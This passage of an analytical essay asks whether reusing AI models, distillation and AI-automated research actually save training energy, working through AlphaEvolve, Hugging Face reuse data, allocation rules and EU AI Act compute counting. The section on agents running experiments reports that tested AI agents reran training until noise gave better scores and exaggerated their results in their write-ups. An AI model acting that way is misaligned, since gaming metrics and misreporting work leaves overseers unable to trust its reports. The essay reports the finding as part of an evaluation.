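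The estimate leaves out the energy used to train the two Gemini models that wrote the code. This is reasonable when deciding whether to run the search, because Google had already trained the models for other purposes, but not when claiming that AlphaEvolve's savings offset the energy used to train Gemini. A model that cuts the energy of later training by 1% needs 100 later runs of its own size to save as much energy as its training used. If each run used twice as much energy as the one before, six would be enough, but the sixth would use 64 times as much as the original.

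The 0.7% of data-centre computing capacity that AlphaEvolve recovered is harder to convert into energy. Patterson and colleagues put Google's total energy use in 2019 at 12.2 million MWh, and 0.7% of that is about 85,000 MWh a year, or 66 times the energy used to train GPT-3. Google's energy use has changed since then, and recovered capacity is not the same as saved electricity, because an idle processor draws more power once it has a job. Energy use falls only if Google would otherwise have run that job on additional machines. In its 2025 public announcement of *AlphaEvolve*, Google DeepMind describes the benefit as extra capacity: "more tasks can be completed on the same computational footprint".

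### Later reports

A year later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) listed many more uses of the system but gave no energy figures and no new figure for Gemini's training or the company's data centres. Google now uses the system regularly in chip design. The payments company Klarna doubled the training speed of one of its largest models with it, and the software company Schrödinger used it to speed up the training and running of its models of atomic forces about fourfold.

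These gains are much larger than 1%, probably in part because Google's engineers had already tuned the Gemini kernel by hand. Doubling the training speed could halve the energy of each Klarna run if the chips draw the same power, but the announcement does not give the model's size, how often Klarna trains it, or how much energy the search used.

Other groups are building similar systems. *Autopoiesis* (2026), a paper on software that adapts itself while serving language models, lists Meta's KernelEvolve as related work. KernelEvolve writes kernels for different kinds of AI chip. *Kernel-Smith* (2026) applies an open-source version of AlphaEvolve's method to graphics chips. After each attempt, the model gets detailed feedback on whether its code compiles, gives correct results and runs faster.

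The essay *An apple picking model for AI R&D* reports that in January 2026 a system called TTT-Discover beat the best human version of a kernel used in AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's protein-structure model, by more than 15%. The engineers who had set the task said that the system's strategy resembled the best human one but was better executed. The essay also reports that AI helped with four recent improvements in a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. For comparison, people working on the same contest in 2024 developed Muon, a new method of adjusting a model's parameters, which cut the training time by 21%.

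Speeding up a kernel shortens training in proportion to the kernel's share of the training time. If a kernel takes 5% of the training time, making it 15% faster shortens training by about 0.7%. Muon's 21% figure applies to the whole run.

### Agents that run their own experiments

Searches like AlphaEvolve work on problems where a program can score each attempt quickly and reliably. Much of the research that makes training more efficient is harder to score this way, and developers now give it to AI agents, which plan experiments, write the code and run it. These experiments use energy whether or not the agents find an improvement.

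*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports a test by Epoch AI in which each agent had to invent a training method, for use after pretraining, that would beat a strong existing one. Owen and Bye compared the results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a method recently published by human researchers in which a model learns from its own mistakes. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, neither of which had seen the SDPO paper, each received 3,000 GPU-hours and no internet access.

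Sol's method achieved 15% of SDPO's gain when scores were compared after similar training times, and Fable 5's method failed to improve performance. Sol's figure rises to 35% if one ignores that its method made training much slower. The 15% figure is the one that matters for energy, because a method that scores higher by computing for longer may save no energy.

Both agents also wasted some computing by repeating nearly identical training runs until random variation produced a better score. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Both write-ups exaggerated the results. Owen and Bye conclude that people would have to check everything the agents did, which can require more runs.

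At Olmo 3's energy use per GPU-hour, 3,000 GPU-hours is about 4.1 MWh, more than half the energy of the Evolved Transformer search. This excludes the energy of running the agent itself. Suppose, hypothetically, that an agent used 4.1 MWh to find a method that cut 10% from the 5.7 MWh of additional training that turned the Olmo 3 base model into Instruct. The method would save 0.57 MWh per use, so it would take 8 uses to recover the energy used by the agent's experiments. If only one attempt in ten succeeded, it would take 72 uses to recover the energy of all ten.

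Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, did better, but they had probably seen the SDPO paper in training, and neither fully matched it. Owen and Bye expect progress to be fast. Their test also doesn't show whether people would have used less computing, because they don't compare the agents' GPU-hours with those SDPO's inventors used.

*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reports a similar pattern in two case studies. Researchers gave agents the central question of an unpublished paper, six days, and thousands of dollars of computing. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the original researchers rejected both results.

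Testing such agents is itself becoming a significant use of energy. OpenRSI, a research group with partners at the University of Washington and Berkeley, is building a benchmark in which agents try to improve real model-development projects. Its sample tasks take 5,815 to 20,864 H100-hours per run, or about 8 to 28 MWh. Testing ten models three times each on the largest task would take about 850 MWh, more than half the energy used to train Olmo 3's larger base model. The benchmark would save energy overall only if developers adopted what the agents found, or used the results to avoid other experiments.

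### Faster research and energy use

Evidence that AI speeds up research does not by itself show that AI saves energy. The most detailed recent example of such evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025.

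The underlying measure is a combined score on many benchmarks. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a summary of the assessment, reports that this score has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR guesses that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration.

This is a rate of progress per year, and energy use depends on a second quantity:

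energy per year = progress per year × energy per unit of progress

If yearly progress rises 1.9-fold, energy use per unit of progress must fall by 47% for yearly energy use to stay the same. We can't tell from the 1.9 figure whether energy use per unit of progress fell, stayed the same or rose.

An apparent doubling of research speed could leave the energy needed for an improvement unchanged, raise it or lower it. Suppose a laboratory needs a year and 1,000 MWh of experiments to make some improvement. If agents write the code for the same experiments in half the time, the laboratory makes the improvement in six months and still uses 1,000 MWh. If the laboratory also runs twice as many experiments because agents make them easy to run, it uses 2,000 MWh. The improvement takes less energy than before only if agents help people choose better experiments and so skip some of the failures.

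AlphaEvolve's kernel work saved both engineering time and training energy. Novikov and colleagues say that the system cut the time needed to optimise a kernel from several months of engineering to days. The energy saving came from a 1% reduction in Gemini's training time.

Public information isn't enough to settle the question for Anthropic. METR had access to the company's data on training compute, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. An energy estimate would require the compute Anthropic's experiments used before and after the acceleration, relative to the same measure of progress.

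## What reuse replaces, and how long a model stays in use

The energy saved by any kind of reuse depends on what the downstream developer would have done if the large model had not existed, and how much energy that would have used. Researchers usually have to guess this baseline.

The baseline is a prediction of the energy people would have used without the existing model, which can be very different from the energy needed to make an equally good model some other way. Suppose a clinic adapts a large model to summarise patients' notes. Pretraining a new model to match the result might take 1,500 MWh, but the clinic would never have attempted that. It would have kept writing summaries by hand, so its baseline is close to zero.

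The definition also assumes that only the reused model is unavailable. Someone who adapts Meta's Llama could usually have adapted Alibaba's Qwen instead. In that case the baseline is the energy of adapting Qwen, and reusing Llama saves almost nothing.

### Who the reusers are

The table lists three hypothetical reusers. One is a company that wants a general-purpose model like the larger Olmo 3. The other two each fine-tune a Llama 3 model for 10 GPU-hours, near the low end of the range that Raza and colleagues give. Each of these runs would use 13.6 kilowatt-hours at the same energy per GPU-hour as Olmo 3's pretraining.

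| Reuser | Without the large model | With the large model | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company that would have trained a large model | Pretrains and adapts its own: 1,521 MWh | 5.7 MWh | 1,515 MWh |
| Team that would have used a small, cheap method | Fine-tunes BERT on MNLI: 0.9 kWh | 13.6 kWh | −12.7 kWh |
| Hobbyist who would have built nothing | 0 | 13.6 kWh | −13.6 kWh |

Only the company saves a lot of energy. Replacing a small method sometimes saves a little, as when people adapt JMP instead of training a small model for the same tasks, but in the case above it uses more energy than before. The hobbyist always increases energy use.

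Skipping one pretraining run saves as much energy as about 111,000 such hobbyists use. If the 50,000 or so derivatives of Llama 3 took 10 GPU-hours each, they used about 680 MWh in total, less than half the energy of one pretraining run for the larger Olmo 3 base model. If they took 500 GPU-hours each, the top of the range, they used about 34,000 MWh, as much as 22 such runs. Whether Llama 3 saved energy therefore depends much less on the derivatives than on how many organisations decided not to pretrain a model of their own, which could be a few dozen or zero.

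Real reusers are hard to sort in this way. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), which carries a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese documents, describes a project at Shanghai Jiao Tong University. Researchers selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with GPT-4o mini, and used the resulting 10,750 bilingual examples to train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B further. A university group is very unlikely to have pretrained a model with 72 billion parameters. Without o1 it might have trained Qwen on other examples, and without Qwen it might have picked another open model or another project. Reuse does not save much energy compared with any of these alternatives.

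### What the family trees record

Hugging Face lets developers tag a model with the model it came from. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, used these tags to build family trees from 1.86 million models. Their licence analysis alone covers 320,065 parent-child links.

Many of these links involve no new training. IBM's Granite 3.1 has 146 derivatives over five generations. Of its 18 direct children, 5 are fine-tunes and 13 are quantizations, copies that store the parameters less precisely to save memory. Making a quantization takes little computing, and someone who wanted a smaller copy of Granite would not otherwise have pretrained a model.

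Other derivatives are adapters, small sets of extra parameters that a developer trains while leaving the original ones unchanged. The model with the most children on the site is FLUX.1-dev, an image generator. Hobbyists have made thousands of adapters for such generators, often to imitate an artistic style. Presumably, almost none of them would have trained an image generator from scratch.

The documentation rarely helps show what a derivative replaced. A derivative's description is on average about half as long as its parent's, and about 30% of derivatives include a note that software generated the description. Private derivatives do not appear at all, including those inside companies that might otherwise have trained their own model.

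### Why downloads are a poor measure

In *Economies of Open Intelligence*, Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) used Hugging Face's internal download logs from June 2020 to August 2025. They counted at most one download per user per day and dropped models with fewer than 200 total downloads, which left 851,000 models and 2.2 billion downloads.

Some of these downloads still don't reflect real use. vLLM, a program for running language models, automatically downloads a small model called OPT-125M when its developers test their code. Longpre and colleagues found that old models had suspiciously many downloads for reasons like this, so much of their analysis counts only downloads within a year of a model's release.

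A genuine download doesn't show that someone avoided training a model either. The person may only want to run the model or compare it with another, and a team that downloads one model from several accounts or on several days is counted several times. Three organisations that mostly repackage other developers' models (lmstudio-community, comfy and mlx-community) received over 22% of the downloads of models released in the latest year. Most downloaded models are also small. In 2025 their median size was 406 million parameters, though the mean was 20.8 billion, and downloading a model of the median size could at best have replaced training a similarly small one.

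Reuse is also concentrated in a small share of models. Longpre and colleagues found that the 200 most downloaded models of each week, 2,875 different models over five years, received 49.6% of all downloads. Well over a million other models shared the rest, so a developer who publishes a model can't count on enough reuse to reach break-even.

### The emissions of popular open models

Wang, Ming and colleagues (2026), in *Hugging Carbon*, estimated what it took to train the popular models in the first place. They covered 5,227 models with more than 5,000 downloads each, as of August 2025, and calculated

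emissions = FLOP × (chip power ÷ chip speed) × PUE × time factor × carbon per unit of electricity

The time factor allows for restarts, debugging and delays between chips.

Most developers disclose too little to fill in this formula. Wang and colleagues sorted models into three tiers. Where developers gave the hardware, GPU-hours or FLOP, they calculated emissions directly. Where only part of this was available, they filled the gaps with typical values. For the rest they estimated emissions from the number of parameters or, failing that, used the average of comparable models. About half of the models in their table of tiers are in this last group. (The table adds up to 6,638 models instead of 5,227, and the paper does not explain the difference.)

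The method was tested on 292 models whose developers had published emissions. With the most extreme errors excluded, 74% of the estimates were within a factor of two of the published figure. The estimate for Llama 3.1 405B was 8,176 tonnes, close to the published 8,930, but the estimate for Llama 3 70B was 1,010 tonnes, and the published figure was 1,900.

The total was about 60,000 tonnes of CO₂ equivalent, plus or minus 24,000. The last column shows each group's total divided by its average.

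| Group | Average per model (tonnes) | Total (tonnes) | Implied number of models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foundation and individual models | 12 | 56,000 | about 4,700 |
| Fine-tuned models | 8 | 4,000 | about 500 |

The table has no baseline for emissions without reuse, so it doesn't show that the 56,000 tonnes made the 4,000 tonnes of reuse possible. For the roughly 500 fine-tuned models to offset the 56,000 tonnes by themselves, each would need to have saved about 112 tonnes, more than nine times what the average model in the first row emitted. That is implausible unless many of them replaced very large training runs.

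This doesn't show that the investment failed, because the 56,000 tonnes include models that nobody meant as a base for others, and the 4,000 leave out every private fine-tuned model and every one with fewer than 5,000 downloads. Wang and colleagues also left out closed models, experiments and the energy of running the models. The average of 8 tonnes also looks high. At the world-average carbon intensity they use when a location is missing, it corresponds to about 18 MWh, three times the energy used in the additional training for Olmo 3's larger Instruct model. Filling gaps in the data with averages may have raised the figure.

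### Reused more often than replaced

A break-even count assumes that the model stays in use until enough people have reused it to break even. Kocmi, Macháček and Bojar (2021) accepted in *The Reality of Multi-Lingual Machine Translation* that published models could save CO₂, but only if people reuse them "far more often" than developers update them.

In the earlier invented case (1,000 MWh upfront, 12 MWh to train from scratch, 2 MWh to adapt), 100 reusers save enough energy to offset one base model. Suppose the developer replaces the base model every four months and the reusers adapt each new version. The upfront energy rises to 3,000 MWh a year, and each reuser uses 6 MWh, which saves only 6 MWh compared with training one model from scratch. It then takes 500 reusers to offset the upfront energy.

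Four months is a realistic time for a leading commercial model to remain its company's flagship. *Can AI companies become profitable?* (Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho, 2026) dates GPT-5's time in that position at OpenAI from 7 August to 11 December 2025. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had arguably overtaken it within three months. OpenAI made about $2 billion in gross profit during GPT-5's four months as flagship, after spending about $5 billion on research and development in the four months before the launch. At that rate, it would have needed about ten months to recover that spending. Sevilla and colleagues compare such models to infrastructure that loses its value quickly.

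These figures measure money, and profit from serving customers doesn't show how much energy was saved. A successor also reuses some of the earlier work. GPT-5.1 belonged to the same generation as GPT-5, so only the later GPT-5.2, which may have a new base, would have needed another pretraining run. Still, people have little time to build on a model before a better one arrives.

Open models may stay in use longer, because nobody can withdraw a copy that people have downloaded. But Longpre and colleagues observe that better or more efficient versions typically appear "well within one year". Laufer and colleagues found that the ten largest model families on Hugging Face grew slowly at first, then quickly, then levelled off. In *Hugging Carbon*, yearly emissions from training popular models rose from about 450 tonnes in 2020–21 to more than 40,000 in 2024–25. About two thirds of the total came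 from the latest year, from models that had had little time to offset their training emissions through reuse.

### Several developers making the same thing

The condition gets harder to meet when several organisations train similar models at once. Suppose ten companies would each spend 1,000 MWh on a base model if no open one existed. If one developer trains and publishes a suitable model for 1,000 MWh, the net saving is 9,000 MWh, ignoring the small amounts of energy used for adaptation. If three developers publish equally good models, the saving falls to 7,000 MWh. The second and third models use 1,000 MWh each and save nothing, because the first already meets the ten companies' needs.

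Each of the three developers could still claim to have spared the same ten companies a training run. Their claims would total 30,000 MWh, although the companies would have used only 10,000 MWh to train their own models.

Developers duplicate each other's work to some extent. Longpre and colleagues mention popular open models with a hundred billion parameters or more from seven different organisations, including Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3, Mixtral, Grok-1, MiniMax's models, Snowflake Arctic and Nvidia's Nemotron. Wang and colleagues attribute 23,000 tonnes of their total to the United States and 20,000 to China, so neither country's developers simply built on the other's models.

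The leading closed developers have even less scope for sharing, since they don't publish their parameters. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI had computing power equal to about 1.7 million H100 chips, Anthropic at least 1 million and xAI 600,000 to 700,000. Google and Meta also have labs of this rank, and all five companies together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute. The rest went to smaller language-model developers, to running open models, and to AI for images, biology and other fields.

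How much of this energy is wasted is a matter of judgement. If five companies each trained one model on the scale of Grok 4, the final training runs would use about 1,550 GWh in total. Sharing one model would save four fifths of that. But the models differ in what they do well, competition probably makes them better, and few companies would want to depend on a rival's model.

### Whether followers can skip the experiments

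Developers that follow the leaders might save energy even without reusing their parameters, by learning from them what works. Since experiments take most of the compute, this could be the largest saving.

Denain and Wu propose a test of this idea. If a company behind the leaders can skip experiments, final training runs should take up a larger share of its research spending. The companies' shares imply that for every dollar spent on final runs, OpenAI spent $9.40 on other research compute, Z.ai $7.10 and MiniMax $3.40. MiniMax fits the prediction, but Z.ai's ratio is close to OpenAI's, and leaving out MiniMax's video models would bring its ratio close to Z.ai's.

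Even if the MiniMax figure is accurate, it doesn't translate directly into a saving. MiniMax spent $141 million in total, including about $32 million on final runs. If it had needed OpenAI's proportion of experiments, the same final runs would have implied a total of about $330 million. The difference of about $190 million is a saving from the leaders' work only if MiniMax would otherwise have spent it. MiniMax might not have had that money. In that case, it would have spent the same $141 million without the leaders' work and ended up with worse models, so their work would have saved no compute.

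Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) cites the same two companies' spending as evidence that followers still have to experiment. It also gives examples of fast imitation. A small academic team nearly reproduced AlphaFold 2 within seven months using roughly half the compute, although its model's average accuracy score was 80, compared with 90 for AlphaFold 2. After OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, several laboratories followed within months, some using several times less compute.

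Comparing an imitator's compute with the leader's leaves out what the imitator would have done without the leader. Once one laboratory has shown that something can be done, others try to do it too. If a company trained a reasoning model only because o1 had shown it was possible, then o1 caused an extra training run, however efficient that run was.

The essay is more optimistic about training on a leading model's outputs, with a guess that this cuts the compute needed for broadly similar abilities several-fold, though probably not tenfold. The gain is larger for narrow skills and smaller for small student models. DeepSeek-R1 scores 79.8% on AIME, a mathematics competition, while its distilled versions score 72.6% with 32 billion parameters and 28.9% with 1.5 billion. Both started from Qwen models that Alibaba had already pretrained, so distillation replaced some of the training for reasoning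 but not the pretraining.

### The distillation allegations

The clearest known attempt by followers to use a leader's outputs is one that Anthropic alleges. Its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude. It attributes over 13 million of these to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Just Security, a law and policy site, reports that OpenAI made a similar complaint about DeepSeek employees to a US House committee.

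Denain and Wu point out that the campaign fits MiniMax's low spending on experiments. But the spending they analysed ended in September 2025, and Anthropic gives no dates for the campaign, which may have come later.

Anthropic says such campaigns let competitors acquire abilities at "a fraction of the cost" of developing them independently, but it gives no figure for either cost. Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax's exchanges contained about 100 billion tokens. At GPT-3's rate of 0.4 kilowatt-hours per 100 pages, and assuming 700 tokens to a page, writing that much text would take about 570 MWh. The true figure is probably lower, because some of the tokens were MiniMax's prompts and because chips have improved since GPT-3. Anthropic's suppliers used that electricity, so MiniMax's records would not include it.

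A teacher model may also stay in use only briefly. When Anthropic released a new model partway through the campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

US officials raised the issue with Chinese regulators in Chengdu in July 2026. According to a US official quoted by Reuters in AsiaOne's article, the Chinese side defended distillation as a standard technique in AI development and said it was open to acting where the conduct amounted to intellectual property theft, but made no concrete commitments. Both sides agree that distillation is a standard technique. It is legal, and Anthropic calls it a widely used and legitimate method that leading laboratories routinely apply to their own models. The dispute is about fraudulent accounts and breaches of companies' terms.

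They disagree more about how much distillation achieves. The US official said that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters that it was one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. If the official is right, the leaders' models may have spared Chinese developers a great deal of experimentation, but if the other two are right, much of the progress came from the developers' own research, which also used energy. Neither side has published the compute figures needed to settle the question.

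A former Alibaba engineer said distillation is attractive because a team can keep a good answer from one expensive query and train on it repeatedly. The researchers in Shanghai who trained Qwen on o1's answers warned that relying too much on distillation could stifle original innovation and leave developers dependent on breakthroughs by more advanced companies. Those companies would still have to run the experiments behind each breakthrough, so the developers who follow them save energy only as long as someone else keeps using it.

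## Dividing one model's cost among those who reuse it

Developers who fine-tune a published model or train on its outputs benefit from energy that somebody else used to train it. When they report the energy used for their own models, they have to decide how much of that earlier energy to include. The right figure depends on which of two questions they want to answer.

As with shared experiments, the energy figure for a team that reuses a model can be attributional or consequential. Attributional figures divide the base model's energy among the teams and should add up to the total. The consequential figure is the change in energy use when one more team reuses the model. For the same team, the two figures can differ by hundreds of megawatt-hours.

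### One base model and its reusers

Suppose a developer uses 900 MWh to train a base model and then publishes it. Developers A, B and C adapt it with 10, 20 and 70 MWh, bringing the total to 1,000 MWh. Later, developer D adapts the same model with 100 MWh. The table shows how much of the 900 MWh each rule assigns to each developer, with an arrow showing any change after D arrives.

| Rule | A | B | C | D | Base model's developer |
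|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treat the base as already paid for | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 900 |
| Equal shares | 300 → 225 | 300 → 225 | 300 → 225 | 225 | 0 |
| Shares by own energy | 90 → 45 | 180 → 90 | 630 → 315 | 450 | 0 |
| Fixed share, expecting ten reusers | 90 | 90 | 90 | 90 | 630 → 540 |

If the base model's energy is divided in proportion to the energy each developer used itself, adding the fourth developer cuts C's total (including its own 70 MWh) from 700 to 385 MWh, although C has done nothing. If A, B and C have already published their figures and never revise them, the four developers' reported shares will add up to 1,350 MWh for a base model that took 900 MWh to train.

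None of these shares predicts how D's decision changes total energy use, because that depends on what D would have done otherwise. Reuse saves 900 MWh if D would have trained a similar model from scratch with 1,000 MWh, but adds 100 MWh if D would have done nothing. A team that decided against adapting the model to avoid "its" 225 MWh would save only the 100 MWh used for adaptation, because the rest had already been used.

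### Arguments for and against each rule

The simplest rule is for reusers to count only the energy they add, not the energy used to train the base model. They need no information from anyone else, and their figures never change. The reported figures also sum to the total energy used, provided that the base model's developer reports the 900 MWh. If the developer publishes nothing, most of the energy goes unreported.

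A more fundamental objection is that reuse creates demand for the next model. Suppose that for every 100 teams that adopt the current model, the developer trains a successor, which also takes 900 MWh. One adoption in 100 then triggers a new training run, so each adds 9 MWh on average. In the earlier case of a team that uses 2 MWh to adapt a model instead of 12 MWh to train one, this cuts the saving from 10 MWh to 1 MWh. If 50 adoptions were enough to trigger a successor, each would add 18 MWh on average, and reuse would increase energy use.

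Under these assumptions the consequential figure equals an equal share, since 900 MWh divided among 100 teams is also 9 MWh each. How much the objection matters depends on why developers train new models, which nobody seems to have measured. OpenAI must recover its research spending from customers, so paid use clearly helps fund new models. One more free download brings in no money and probably has much less influence on whether a developer trains another model. Meta pretrained Llama 2 when outsiders could already adapt several public models, which suggests that competition mattered more to Meta than demand from reusers.

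Dividing the energy equally requires only a count of reusers, but no complete count exists because companies adapt models privately. The rule also treats all reusers alike. If a hobbyist who used 13.6 kilowatt-hours joined A, B, C and D, each of the five would be assigned 180 MWh, about 13,000 times what the hobbyist used. A developer could also reduce the share per model by splitting one project into several.

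Dividing the base model's energy in proportion to each reuser's own energy use avoids both problems. The hobbyist's share is tiny, and splitting a project doesn't change its share. But energy used in adaptation is a poor measure of how much someone relies on the base model. A company that only writes prompts does no training and would be assigned none of the 900 MWh, even if its whole business ran on the model. The rule also exaggerates savings. If C had halved its own energy use to 35 MWh before D arrived, the real saving would have been 35 MWh, but C's reported total would have fallen by about 180 MWh, from 700 to 520, while A's rose from 100 to about 148 and B's from 200 to about 297.

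With a fixed share, the base model's developer can publish one number along with the model, much as a company spreads the price of a machine over its expected working life. But the share depends on a forecast of how many teams will reuse the model. If the developer expects ten and 20 reuse it, the rule assigns them 1,800 MWh in total, twice what the training took. A developer who optimistically expected 1,000 would assign each team 0.9 MWh and, if only four reused the model, keep nearly all of the 900 MWh.

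### When one model helps to make another

Dividing the energy use is harder when reuse happens in stages. Suppose training a teacher model takes 900 MWh, generating training data with it takes 30 MWh, and training a student on that data takes 60 MWh. Generating data with the student for a third model then takes 10 MWh, and training the third model takes 200 MWh. The whole chain uses 1,200 MWh.

| What each developer reports | Teacher | Student | Third model | Sum |
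|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything upstream, in full | 900 | 990 | 1,200 | 3,090 |
| Its own training run only | 900 | 60 | 200 | 1,160 |
| Its own training and the data written for it | 900 | 90 | 210 | 1,200 |
| As above, but the teacher's developer publishes nothing | – | 90 | 210 | 300 |

The first row counts the teacher's training three times. This is harmless when looking at one model at a time, since 1,200 MWh went into the third model and its ancestors, but the figures can't be added together. The second row leaves out the 40 MWh used to write data. The last row leaves out three quarters of the energy, as is likely when the teacher is a commercial model.

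Developers can also pass shares of their energy use down the chain, as long as each one subtracts what it passes on. If the teacher's developer passes on 90 MWh and keeps 810, the student's total becomes 180 MWh. If the student's developer then passes on half of that total, the student keeps 90 MWh and the third model has 300. The three models still add up to 1,200 MWh.

Published studies can leave out shared energy use or count it more than once. Lambert and Luccioni write that an earlier comparison of distilled and ordinary language models largely treated the teacher's training and the distillation itself as sunk costs. Their own measurements include the energy of running the teacher but count it in full for every student, even though the teacher wrote each synthetic dataset only once and students of all three sizes trained on it. The three students' totals add up to 85.6 kilowatt-hours,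 although the work took about 64.4.

The choice of rule can change which method looks better. The next table shows different ways to divide the teacher's 10.6 kilowatt-hours among the three students.

| Student's parameters | Plain fine-tuning (kWh) | Synthetic data, teacher charged in full (kWh) | Synthetic data, equal shares (kWh) | Synthetic data, shares by training energy (kWh) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
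| 1 billion | 7.0 | 16.7 | 9.6 | 7.2 |
| 7 billion | 19.5 | 28.3 | 21.2 | 21.1 |
| 13 billion | 34.6 | 40.7 | 33.6 | 36.1 |

The largest student takes less energy with synthetic data than with plain fine-tuning under equal shares, but more under the other two rules. The total for all three students, which doesn't depend on the rule, is 64.4 kilowatt-hours with synthetic data and 61.1 without.

### What the accounting standards require

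ISO 14044, the international standard for life cycle assessment, ranks the ways to handle impacts shared by several products. Practitioners should first try to avoid dividing the impacts, either by splitting a process into separate parts or by widening the study to cover all the products together. If that fails, they should divide the impacts by a physical relationship, such as mass, and only then by something else, such as economic value. The shares must add up to the original total, and where several rules seem reasonable, practitioners must test how much the result depends on the choice.

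This order is hard to apply to a base model. One pretraining run serves every reuser, so nobody can split it, and every reuser gets a copy of the same parameters, so there is no natural equivalent of mass to divide the cost by. That leaves widening the study to cover the base model and all its adaptations, and reporting 1,000 MWh for A, B and C together. For reused and recycled materials, the standard also allows dividing by the number of later uses. This is close to the fixed share in the example and also requires a forecast of that number.

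The Greenhouse Gas Protocol, which most large companies follow in their climate reports, has a similar order of preference in its product standard, which is explicitly attributional. Its rules for companies instead count the emissions from making a machine in the year the company buys it, without spreading them over later years. A company must also keep any emissions that its products help others avoid separate from its own total. A developer that follows these rules therefore can't subtract its reusers' savings from its training emissions.

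The Green Software Foundation, an industry group, has a measure for software called Software Carbon Intensity:

score = (energy × carbon per unit of energy + share of hardware manufacture) ÷ number of units

A unit can be a user or a request, for instance. Wang and colleagues point out that the general measure does not use information about a model's training. The Foundation has since written a version for AI with separate scores for providing a model and for using one, so a user's score can exclude training.

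Wang and colleagues also write that life-cycle standards do not cover AI training. That seems slightly too strong, since France's published General Reference Framework for Frugal AI applies life cycle assessment to AI. The telecoms regulator Arcep (2025) suggested to the European Commission that EU standards could draw on this framework so that people could compare the largest providers' models.

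Most developers who report any emissions use the simplest rule, which leaves out the parent model's emissions. *The Hidden AI Race* (Agarwal and Chakraborti, 2025) describes the optional emissions field in Hugging Face's model descriptions. A developer enters one number and states whether it is for pretraining or fine-tuning, and there is no place for a share of the parent model's emissions. This rule would give consistent accounts if the parents' developers filled in the field too, but according to Wang and colleagues, the field is filled in for less than 0.2% of the site's models.

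Comparisons that don't separate pretraining from adapting an existing model can also mislead. Agarwal and Chakraborti found that university projects had the highest emissions and community projects had lower ones. But they don't list the type of training among the fields they analyzed, so the result may partly reflect who pretrains models and who only adapts them.

### How the EU counts compute from earlier models

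The EU's AI Act places extra duties on providers of the most capable models, and presumes that a model is in this group if its cumulative training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP. Providers therefore need to know which earlier computation to include. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain in detail what to count. They are not binding, but the Commission will use them in enforcement.

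| Computation | Included in the cumulative total? |
|---|---|
| Training a model whose parameters the new model starts from | Yes |
| Writing synthetic data that is not publicly accessible, including discarded answers | Yes |
| Writing synthetic data that is publicly accessible | No |
| Training the teacher used in distillation | No |
| Exploratory research and failed experiments in data generation | No |
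| Evaluating the model | No |

If a developer generates 100 answers and trains on the best ten, all 100 count. For models outside the most capable group, the Commission includes only the computation that directly updates the parameters, which excludes data generation.

The Commission wrote these rules to identify capable models, and they would work poorly for dividing up energy use. With MWh in place of FLOP, the rule on inherited parameters would give A, B and C totals of 910, 920 and 970 MWh, or 2,800 MWh for work that took 1,000. This doesn't matter for the Commission's purpose, because nobody needs to add the totals together. A developer who copies a model's parameters would include all the energy used to train it, but one who distils the same model would include none, so the student in the chain would count 90 MWh and leave out the 900 MWh used to train its teacher. The rules also largely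 omit development compute, which made up most of Olmo 3's energy use.

The Commission's rule for downstream developers is closer to an accounting rule. Someone who modifies another provider's model takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original's training compute. In the example, the threshold would be 300 MWh, and none of the reusers reaches it. Even the additional training for Olmo 3's larger Think model took about 6% as much energy as training its base model. The Commission accepts that few current modifications may meet the threshold.

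Modifiers who can't find out or estimate the original model's training compute use a threshold of a third of 10²⁵ FLOP if the model is in the most capable group and a third of 10²³ FLOP if it is not. For a model trained with 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, that lowers the threshold from 10²⁶ to about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so a modifier who doesn't know the original's compute can acquire legal duties after using much less compute.

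According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, developers who cross the threshold document only their own changes and new training data. This in effect treats the base model's energy as already accounted for, which avoids double counting. But developers below the threshold document nothing, so the records would include the 900 MWh and leave out the 200 MWh that A, B, C and D used. If the base model's own developer had done the same four adaptations, the Commission would treat them as later stages of one model, and the developer would have to update its documentation to cover them.

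A July update from the law firm Mayer Brown (2026) dates the Commission's guidelines on general-purpose AI to 18 July 2026. This is probably a misprint, because the Commission published the existing guidelines on 18 July 2025 and the same date in 2026 was a Saturday. However, there may have been a change in 2026.

### The energy records that the AI Act requires

Providers of general-purpose models must also document their models' known or estimated energy consumption, as Digital Watch's *EU consultation closes on AI energy measurement* explains. Two features of the law limit how useful this documentation is for dividing a base model's energy among those who reuse it.

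Providers must give the documentation to the EU's AI Office or national authorities on request, but they don't have to publish it. A downstream developer who wanted to report a share of the base model's energy would therefore usually have no figure to divide.

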